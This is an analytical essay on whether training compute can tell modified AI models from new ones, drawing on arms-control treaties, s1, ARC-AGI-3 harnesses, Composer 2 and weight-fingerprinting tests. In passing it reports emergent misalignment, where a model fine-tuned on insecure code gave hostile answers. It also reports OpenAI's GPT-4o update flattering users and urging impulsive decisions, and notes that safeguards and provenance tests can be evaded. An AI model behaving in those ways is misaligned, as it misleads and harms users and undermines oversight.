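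They suggested that researchers apply one method of alteration at several strengths to several models, measure how much each model's capability profile changed, and check whether the indicator predicted the change. If it did, the regulator could decide how much behavioural change to accept and set a limit on the indicator accordingly. For quantisation, for example, they suggested reducing the precision of three older language models to eight, six and four bits and testing the results.

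They did not carry out these experiments, and they deliberately left the thresholds to policymakers. They also left "propensities", or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, for later work. This is a serious omission for a safety rule, because fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests could leave its scores in all four domains unchanged.

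## How well training compute measures a change in an AI model

Throw-weight limited what a missile could carry, but training compute does not limit what a model can do, because it measures the effort that went into a change rather than the finished model. A model can change a great deal after a little further training, and sometimes changes very little after a lot. The European one-third rule still relies on compute, and regulators have some good practical reasons to want such a number.

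### Small training runs with large effects

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to get a model to reason step by step. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 difficult questions, each with a written-out chain of reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

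| Test | Questions | Original model | After fine-tuning | With "budget forcing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 30 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 500 | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | 198 | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

The AIME score nearly doubled, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain was seven more correct answers. The MATH500 result is more reliable, since wrong answers fell from 80 to 37.

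The fine-tuning used very little compute. Epoch AI puts the peak speed of the H800, an export version of the H100, at just under 10¹⁵ operations per second. Even if all 16 chips had run at that speed throughout, the fine-tuning would have used no more than 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For an ordinary general-purpose model whose original training compute the modifier does not know, the European limit is more than 1,300 times higher.

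Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on their full pool of 59,000 questions and found no substantial gain over the 1,000 they had picked. When they instead chose 1,000 questions at random, only for variety, or only for length of reasoning, the AIME score was about 30 percent lower on average than with their original selection.

The team later released an improved version, s1.1, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that s1.1 covers several sizes of Qwen model, so the recipe was not specific to one model. But s1.1 is weaker evidence than an independent replication on a different family of models, because it comes from the same project and the same family.

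One defence of compute as a measure is that the fine-tuning created very little. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which returns to the s1 experiment, concludes that the ability to reason was already "latent in pretrained weights". On this view, the ability came from the first training run and the 1,000 examples only brought it out. That may well be right, but it doesn't help a regulator who tested the original model and recorded a score of 26.7 percent. The Americans had a similar worry about the ballast in the Soviet SS-20, that a small change might give the missile more range than it had shown in tests.

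Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in areas that the new training data did not cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original gave none. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

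Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that narrow fine-tuning had broad effects, but some questions brought out far worse answers than others. They could predict some of this variation from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. They also tried different training schedules, and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and left the model better behaved elsewhere. The damage therefore depends partly on what the original model was like, which a FLOP count does not measure.

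The best-known case outside a laboratory is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not say how much compute the update took, so the case can't show that a small training run caused the problem. The company had, however,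 expected "a fairly subtle update" and did not announce it in advance, and it later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

Testing the model's behaviour did not catch the problem either. OpenAI's tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and released it anyway. Anyone who replaces compute with behavioural tests, as Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed, has to know which behaviour to test for.

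### Changes that need no training

The last column of the s1 table shows a gain that required no training. It comes from budget forcing, a technique in the software that runs the model. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software adds the word "Wait" and makes it continue, which often leads it to correct a mistake. This raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, though the gain levelled off after about six repetitions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), which covers 14 models, some of them with up to 12 added "Waits", found that longer reasoning is not yet effective for tasks that depend on factual knowledge. Longer reasoning helps little when the model hasn't learned the fact it needs.

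A much larger effect appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. Scoring is based on how many actions they need compared with people. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

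| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison, 62.7 against 99.9 percent, uses the best score from each column, and those two scores come from different effort settings. At the high setting alone, the gap is 45 points. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra's parameters were the same throughout.

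OpenAI had found something similar two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The official harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and deleting the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the harness caused the low score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

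The harness explains only part of Astra's success. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, so the new model accounts for about 55 points of the difference and the more generous harness for the other 37.

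A model's score means little without a description of the harness, just as a throw-weight figure means little without a range. But a company can make its model more useful to customers by selling it with a better harness, while flying an old missile with a heavier load over a shorter distance did not make it more useful in a war.

The same model can also behave differently under different safeguards. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the two have identical weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had done the same in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

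In Fable 5.1, a monitoring program reads the model's internal activity and flags anything that looks related to cyberattacks. A second AI model then helps decide whether to block the request. On most of Anthropic's services, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers a blocked request instead.

The safeguards greatly affect what the user gets. With them switched off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 attempts. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, did so in 131. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the safeguards blocked requests so consistently that the company publishes no separate scores for Fable 5.1 and calls its performance on such tasks nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8.

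A compute rule would treat Fable and Mythos as one model. That is right if the regulator worries about theft, because a thief could run the weights without the safeguards, which are separate from them. But the rule would be wrong for a regulator who wants to know what the public can do with the product. Anthropic could turn Fable into Mythos for any customer without further training, and it concedes that a determined user might, with extreme difficulty, get past the safeguards.

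### When later training outweighs the first run

For several years, developers improved AI systems mainly by training new base models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training. Developers have since put much more of their effort into reinforcement learning on existing base models.

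The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that later training alone drove the company's gains for 18 months. An earlier SemiAnalysis article, written after o3, said that spending on reinforcement learning was generally small compared with spending on pre-training. If both are right, some of the largest improvements of the period came from further training that may have used less than a third of the original compute.

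At least one company has since reported using more compute to modify a model than went into the base. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. After users noticed traces of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). VentureBeat reported the same split.

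Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the model starts from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2 and was trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks. The blog Build Fast with AI interprets the company's chart as showing that Moonshot's two rounds of training used 15 percent of the compute and Cursor's training used 85 percent.

A modifier reaches the one-third limit when it has used a third as much training compute as the original model, or a quarter of the combined total. Cursor says that it supplied three quarters of the total for Composer 2 and that the other quarter went into the base model.

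| | Base model's share | Modifier's share | Modification as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the one-third limit | 75% | 25% | 33% |
| Composer 2 | 25% | 75% | 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% | 567% |

Composer 2 is therefore at nine times the limit, and the result would change only if Cursor had overstated its own compute ninefold. The imprecision of "about a quarter" is too small to matter here. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead gives the figure as a quarter of the pre-training. On that reading, the reinforcement learning would be additional compute, and the ratio would be higher.

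Robinson was responding to a suggestion that Cursor had repackaged someone else's model, so he had a reason to stress the company's own contribution. Moonshot's public statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), mentions Cursor's "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" but does not give its share of the compute. A regulator would want to see the records. Still, the Commission expected its rule to cover downstream modifiers only in exceptional circumstances, and a plausible case appeared within eight months.

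Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lets readers compare this large modification with its effect. Cursor first continued pre-training the model on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
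| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The largest gain is on Cursor's own benchmark, which it built from its engineers' work and which resembles the training tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, the gain is 8.6 points using Cursor's score for Kimi, but less than one point using Moonshot's. Cursor calls the two models similar on that test. By Cursor's account, adding three times the original compute made the model much better for its customers, but perhaps hardly any better on this public test. None of these tests covers dangerous abilities.

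#### Two kinds of FLOP

Adding pre-training compute to reinforcement learning compute assumes that an operation in one changes the model about as much as an operation in the other. In pre-training, the model gets a correction for every word fragment it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may produce hundreds of thousands of fragments before it gets a single score. Cursor says this makes it hard to tell which decision helped or hurt, and it developed a way to give more specific feedback partway through the model's output.

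This is one reason to expect less change from a given amount of reinforcement learning, but nobody knows of a fixed ratio between the two. Epoch AI thinks that the data on scaling reinforcement learning is thin and that developers have probably made the training much more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, a threshold based on how much a third of the compute could do in 2025 would be too loose a few years later.

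Chips also work less efficiently in reinforcement learning, much of which consists of generating answers. Epoch AI assumes that they achieve 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer spends three million chip-hours on pre-training at 25 percent of peak speed, and another company adds 1.5 million chip-hours of reinforcement learning at 12.5 percent. The second company has used half as many chip-hours as the first but only a quarter as many FLOP. It is over the one-third limit in chip-hours but under it in FLOP, so an inspector who can count only chips and days may reach the wrong answer.

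### The case for compute

Training compute is easier to agree on than behaviour. Two auditors with the same records of a model's size and training data should calculate similar figures, even if they disagree about which abilities matter, but they could reach opposite conclusions about Composer 2 if they chose different benchmarks.

Before training begins, a developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use, because it has to reserve the chips. By contrast, OpenAI learned that its GPT-4o update was too flattering only after releasing it. A rule based on compute can therefore require tests or a notification while there is still time to act on them.

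A large modification is also hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 15,600 H800 chips for 30 days at a quarter of their peak speed, whereas the s1 fine-tuning took about seven chip-hours. The larger run would need a lot of expensive hardware, electricity and cooling, which would leave bills and contracts even if the developer kept no honest log.

Reinforcement learning, however, is easier to spread across sites. Cursor's training job for Composer 2 used graphics chips in three regions and generated answers on separate clusters in the United States and Europe. After each training step, the job sent those clusters only the changes to the model's parameters, which compressed to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. The clusters needed no direct connection to the training site. An inspector watching a single building would have seen only part of the run.

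Compute also predicts improvement fairly well when the method stays the same. Cursor tested this on a smaller Qwen model by giving it three different amounts of further pre-training on code. Each version then received the same brief fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards at the end. This helps a company plan its next run, but a regulator has to compare modifications by companies that use different data and methods.

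### How a threshold goes wrong

A compute threshold will miss modifications like s1 and emergent misalignment, where a small amount of well-chosen or badly chosen data changes the model greatly. It will also catch some large runs that achieve little. A limit anywhere between 1,000 and 59,000 examples would have put two of Muennighoff and colleagues' models in different classes, even though the two had similar abilities.

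The first error is probably more common. Companies don't willingly spend millions of dollars on training that changes nothing, so a run above the threshold is decent evidence that the model has changed in some way, but a run below it is poor evidence that the model hasn't. A regulator can therefore reasonably decide to test a model because the figure is high, but should be much more reluctant to skip testing because the figure is low.

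Lowering the threshold would cover too many harmless changes and still miss some that matter. To catch s1, the limit would have to be below 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which anyone with 16 rented H100s could exceed in a few hours at ordinary efficiency. The rule would then cover a vast number of harmless adjustments by students and small firms, each of which would need paperwork or a test. Even a limit of zero would miss Astra's better harness and the removal of Fable's safeguards, because neither involves further training.

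## Telling a modified AI model from one trained from scratch

The European one-third rule applies only to someone who has modified an existing model, so a regulator first has to know that an earlier model existed. Developers don't always volunteer this. Cursor, for example, delayed naming the model it had built Composer 2 on.

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters and adjusts them through training, while one who modifies a model starts with parameters that someone else has already trained. Two models trained from different random starting points may become equally good at mathematics, but their individual parameters will have little in common. A modified model usually keeps much of the pattern in the original's parameters, and most methods of tracing descent look for what remains of that pattern.

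### The accusation against Huawei

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub, claiming that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Reuters reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* that it could not establish who was behind HonestAGI.

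Pangu is a "mixture of experts": parts of each layer exist in many versions, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each word fragment. The paper alleged that Pangu was made by "upcycling", in which a developer copies parts of an ordinary model several times to make the experts, then continues training. This could explain how a model with 14 billion parameters became one with 72 billion.

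*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models using a simple measure that requires access to both models' weights. Each layer contains four attention matrices, grids of numbers that govern how the model relates words to one another. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each matrix, or how widely its numbers are spread. This gave four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. They then measured how closely the shapes of the two models' curves matched, with a correlation of 1 for identical shapes and around 0 for unrelated ones.

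The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models in the study scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab answered on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. According to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (Zhang, 2025), the accusers had also found a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named Alibaba's Qwen team. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's software, but the software that runs a model is separate from its weights. Alibaba did not immediately comment, and the accusers' analysis soon disappeared from GitHub.

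The main weakness of the accusation is that Yoon and colleagues did not establish how often unrelated models score this high. Suppose one model's standard deviations over four layers are 10, 11, 13 and 14 (in thousandths), and another's are 30, 36, 37 and 45. Their correlation is 0.92 because both sets rise with depth. Real models have dozens of layers, which makes a close match by chance less likely. But neighbouring layers may well have similar values, so 40 layers are not 40 independent pieces of evidence.

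In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later tried the measure on a larger collection of models. Scores for pairs of unrelated models overlapped substantially with scores for pairs from the same series that differed in size. But the measure worked well when one model was a known descendant of the other, and all nine such pairs they list scored at least 0.999.

Pangu's score of 0.927 is lower than those of all nine descendants, but this doesn't rule out copying. Those descendants had gone through ordinary post-training, whereas Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, which could have reduced the resemblance. The score was a good reason to investigate, but it did not prove copying.

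Chen and colleagues' replacement measure, Trace, separated unrelated models from same-series ones more clearly. It squares all the numbers in a matrix, adds them up and takes the square root. If the numbers average about zero, the result is almost proportional to their standard deviation, so most of the improvement probably comes from including the feed-forward matrices. These do much of the other processing in each layer, but Yoon and colleagues left them out of their main measure because upcycling can change them directly.

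### A test with a known error rate

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, February 2025) had already introduced a better method. It tests whether two models began training from independent random weights, and it lets users calculate the chance of a false alarm.

The test relies on the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units, the small processing elements within a layer. If a programmer swaps unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. There is therefore no particular reason for a model's unit 5 to resemble unit 5 of an unrelated model, although it usually resembles unit 5 of the model's descendants.

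In the simplest version of the test, an auditor measures the distance between the two models' weights, then measures it again after each of 99 random shuffles of one model's units. If the models are unrelated, the original order has a one in 100 chance of giving the shortest distance. A faster version matches each unit to a similar one in the other model, checks whether the matched units occupy the same positions, and combines the results from all layers.

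Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all of them. The faster version gave the related pairs p-values (the probability that two unrelated models would match so closely) that were effectively zero. An auditor could therefore set a threshold that falsely flags only one in a million unrelated pairs and still catch every related pair in this sample.

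Llemma, one descendant of Llama 2, was trained on 750 billion more tokens than the original, an increase of 37.5 percent. An outside company that did this much additional training would exceed the European limit, but an auditor could still easily trace the model to Llama 2.

A dishonest developer can defeat these tests with almost no effort by shuffling the hidden units before releasing the model. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. Each hidden unit in these models has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who shuffles the units has to move both sets together. The auditor uses each set separately to match the units of one model to those of the other, then checks whether the two matchings agree.

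This test also works on models with different architectures, and it can show which parts two models share. Its results aren't mathematically guaranteed to be true p-values, but for the 141 unrelated pairs they were distributed much as true p-values would be. The test still identified a Llama 2 descendant after the researchers replaced one of its 32 feed-forward blocks and retrained that block from scratch. They replaced only one block at a time, so a developer who retrained all of them might escape detection.

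They also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starting points. At four stages of training, the second test gave p-values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. The last would wrongly count as a match under the five percent cut-off common in science. Auditors should use a much stricter cut-off, which would miss few real descendants because their p-values are almost zero.

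The test cannot show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third, so an auditor also needs release dates or other records. It also classifies a distilled model as independent if its training started from its own random weights, even if it was trained entirely on another model's answers.

Other methods that use weights are less reliable after modification. *SELF* (Zhang and Zheng, 2025) found that HuRef, an older method, missed some fine-tuned descendants of Llama 2. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that HuRef's scores collapsed when developers had cut whole structures out of a model, while its own measure, based on attention patterns, stayed at 0.9879 or higher. Both papers propose rivals to HuRef, so independent tests would be more convincing.

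### How far a descendant has moved

Chen and colleagues also developed a measure of how much a descendant has changed. Each weight matrix amplifies some patterns, or directions, in its input more than others, and they compared the 256 directions that each model amplifies most. The score is 1 if these directions coincide and falls as they diverge. It uses the worst-aligned directions in the worst-aligned layers, so it reflects the largest changes rather than typical ones.

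| Original model | Modified version | Yoon's measure | Direction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on 10% of the Alpaca data | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on 50% of the Alpaca data | 1.000 | 0.903 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on all the Alpaca data | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's own Instruct version | 0.999 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Alibaba's Instruct version | 1.000 | 0.632 |
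| Qwen3 4B | Alibaba's Thinking version | 0.999 | 0.184 |

More training on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with sample answers, steadily lowered the direction score but barely changed the older measure. But the score doesn't reliably measure how much further training a model has had. When Chen and colleagues trained one mathematics model on the same data with three methods, each produced a different pattern of changes, and one barely changed the directions. The score also can't be used to tell what the model has learned to do.

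### When only the answers are visible

Many companies keep their models' weights secret, so an outsider can only send a model questions and study its answers. Similar answers are weak evidence of descent. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Code Llama's next-token predictions differed more from those of its ancestor, Llama 2, than those of two unrelated models did.

Distillation is also hard to recognise this way. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the first tokens of answers from DeepSeek-V3 with those from other models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models matched DeepSeek-V3 86 percent of the time, while the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 matched it 77 to 85 percent of the time. In a separate test, *TokenPrint* ranked 33 candidates by their similarity to each of five such distilled models. The true base ranked first once and second four times. In two of those four cases, the Instruct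 version of the same base ranked first.

Checking whether a service is running the model it advertises is easier. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models in four languages for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100 or a favourite colour. The whole survey cost $34.44. Models don't choose evenly among the possible answers, and each model favours different ones. By comparing how often each answer came up, Bruckner could verify a model's identity with an equal error rate of 7.3 percent, meaning that the test rejects 7.3 percent of genuine models and accepts 7.3 percent of impostors.

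The test's error rate of 7.3 percent is too high for its result alone to support an accusation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services secretly run a different model. The test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 honest ones, so 60 percent of the accusations would be wrong. The test is much worse at tracing descent, placing a model in the right family only 59.5 percent of the time. The answers also depend partly on post-training, so a modifier could change them without replacing the base model.

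*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports better results for tracing a model's descent from its answers. An auditor with a copy of the suspected base model searches for unusual prompts that make it consistently choose one token over another, then checks whether the suspect model makes the same choices. In tests with five base models and about 700 suspects, the method identified most descendants, including many with further training, and produced almost no false alarms. It works less well when a company limits the number of questions or the detail in the replies.

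### Checking the training records

A developer who trained a model from scratch can supply better evidence than an outsider could extract. It can keep the random starting values, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. A convincing set of checkpoints is much harder to fake than a written log, because training on the recorded data has to turn each checkpoint into the next.

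An inspector could pick two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them, and compare the result with the second checkpoint. The inspector would always need to check the first interval, because a developer that had secretly started from another company's model would have to disguise where its own training began, but could check a random sample of the rest. If five percent of the intervals were false, 20 random checks would miss all of them 36 percent of the time, but 60 would do so less than five percent of the time.

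Those 60 checks would still take a lot of compute. If a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating 60 intervals would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice the training compute of GPT-3. The repeated training would also rarely reproduce the saved weights exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round differently. The inspector would have to accept small differences, so a small deception might go undetected.

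There may be a less demanding way to check a model's starting point. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a model's random starting values leave a fingerprint that survives training. In tests on Qwen-style models, researchers could confirm a model's origin at every stage, even after continued training on different data.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data to test whether one model descends from another. A language model tends to memorize text from late in its training better than text from early on. If a suspect model shows the same bias towards the text another model was trained on last, it probably descends from that model. Because developers shuffle the data at random, an independent model should show no such bias, and an auditor can calculate an exact p-value.

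This test can work using only a model's answers, though it may need a great many. The developer of the original model also has to reveal the order of its training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of that order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that an independent party can verify the result. Further training should weaken the trace, since the suspect model will retain its newest data best.

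### South Korea rules on "from scratch"

South Korea's government is funding large AI models to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology. The five teams in the first round had to submit original models. On 1 January 2026, shortly before the results, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that one of the teams, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

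Ko had compared the models' LayerNorm weights, short lists of numbers that scale the signals between steps. KoreaTechDesk reported a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent, while Sionic's own later account gives 0.99. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, treated as arrows, point in the same direction. When all the numbers are positive, the arrows point in roughly the same direction whether or not the models are related. If two unrelated lists both average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, their expected similarity is about 0.99. Subtracting each list's average first would bring that to about zero.

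Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* acknowledged this problem and said the 0.99 meant little without a comparison with other pairs of models. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public verification meeting in Seoul. According to Digital Today, he also denied that the company had taken another model's source code and manipulated the licence. He said Upstage had used some open-source code to make its model easier to run and had since corrected the attribution.

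The Ministry of Science and ICT announced its decision on 15 January. Upstage, LG AI Research and SK Telecom advanced. The ministry eliminated NC AI because of its scores. Naver Cloud, one of the favourites, performed well enough to pass, but the ministry ruled that its model was not original.

Naver had used the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, including its trained weights. A vision encoder converts pictures into numbers that a language model can process. Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project* reported that Naver acknowledged using the encoder, so the ministry did not need a fingerprint to prove this. Naver argued that it could replace the encoder, according to The Asia Business Daily.

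The ministry required developers to train the whole model from scratch, with their own architecture, data and training process, although they could use open-source tools. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported this definition and Naver's acceptance of the ruling. The test had no equivalent of a five percent tolerance, so one borrowed component was enough to disqualify a model that may have been mostly original. Such a strict test was defensible for a project meant to end reliance on foreign models, but it would be a poor measure of how much a model had changed.

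*Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reported that officials were considering a less absolute "from scratch" criterion for the second round, with graded standards and points. Naver declined to apply again, but in September its consortium beat SK Telecom's for a separate state project to develop a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Times.

It can also be unclear whether a developer's successor model is a modified version of its predecessor. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (July 2026) described a model with 250 billion parameters as "scaled up from Solar Open 1", which had 100 billion. By itself, this phrase could mean that the developer trained a larger model from random weights, or that it enlarged the old model and kept some of its weights.

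### From missile inspections to closed models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders have better access than START I's inspectors, who could measure an exhibited missile only where their hosts allowed. Anyone who downloads Pangu has an exact copy and can examine every number in it, or test it again years later with a better method. As long as someone saves the original weights, the baseline also remains exact, which avoids the problem the Americans had with their poor data on the SS-13.

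Outsiders have much less evidence when a model is closed, and they may be unable to confirm that the company runs the same model for inspectors as for customers.

A company could let an inspector check a model's descent without handing over the weights. Yoon and colleagues' fingerprint has only four numbers per layer, or 192 for a model with 48 layers, and nobody could rebuild the model from them. But Chen and colleagues found that such a small summary makes a weak test. Zhu and colleagues' stronger tests need the weights or the model's internal activity, so the inspector would have to run them on the company's premises and take away only the p-value. American inspectors did something similar when they used a radiation detector beside a closed SS-25 canister.

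Both sides would have to trust that computer, and the inspector would also need to know that it held the model customers use. The company could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weights that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one weight. The inspector could confirm the hash during the visit. Afterwards, anyone could put Bruckner's one-word questions to the public service and compare its answers with those from the inspected copy. A mismatch would justify another visit, though given the error rate it would not prove that the company had swapped models.

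## Designing a new-system rule for an AI agreement

An inspector who has shown that one AI model descends from another still has to decide whether the descendant counts as new. No published proposal seems to apply the SALT II or START I definitions to this question. The closest proposals limit training directly. The most detailed one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligent AI.

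War on the Rocks, a defence website, calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Missile treaties can suggest what an AI agreement should measure and who should reveal it, but they can't show that rival governments would want one.

### What newness should lead to

Negotiators should first decide what happens when a model counts as new, because that determines whether owners will understate or exaggerate changes. If new models are banned, an owner has a reason to claim that a changed model is not new, as the Soviet Union did with the SS-25 missile. An owner has a reason to call a slightly changed model new if that brings an additional allowance, such as permission for more training, as Russia arguably did with the RS-24 missile.

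A duty to retest the model also gives its owner a reason to deny that the model has changed, but usually a weaker one. A company may prefer running two weeks of tests to arguing about them, but it will probably argue if the tests take six weeks and it releases an update every month.

Misclassifying a harmless update as a new system also does less damage if the rule requires a retest instead of imposing a ban, because a retest only delays the update while a ban keeps it off the market. Nobody has yet established how much training, or how large a gain in test scores, makes a model significantly different. Any definition written soon will therefore be rough, which is a good reason for it to trigger a retest rather than a ban.

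If an agreement required tests for each new model and also gave it a training allowance, a single definition of "new" would serve one of these purposes badly. Suppose each model comes with an allowance of 10²³ FLOP for further training, and a company has used 9 × 10²². The company would want its next version to count as new, because that version would get another 10²³ FLOP. If new models also had to undergo six weeks of tests, the company would have to weigh the extra training against the tests, and its claim that the version was new would be weak evidence of how much the model had changed.

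Negotiators could avoid this by writing two definitions of a new system, a broad one to decide which models must be tested and a narrow one to decide which receive the compute allowance. A modestly changed model would then need testing but would get no extra compute. START I had only a narrow definition, which weakened its ban on new heavy missiles.

### Which earlier model to compare with

Under one possible rule, a model would count as new if further training used more than a third as much compute as earlier training, the proportion in the European guidelines. For example, a model's original training uses 100 units of compute. Its owner then modifies it four times, each time using a quarter of the total compute used to train it so far.

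| Version | Compute added | Total compute | Increase over predecessor | Increase over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 100 | | |
| 1 | 25 | 125 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 31 | 156 | 25% | 56% |
| 3 | 39 | 195 | 25% | 95% |
| 4 | 49 | 244 | 25% | 144% |

If inspectors compare each version only with its predecessor, none of the four counts as new, even though the owner has spent more on the modifications than on the original. If they add up all the training since the original, version 2 already exceeds the limit.

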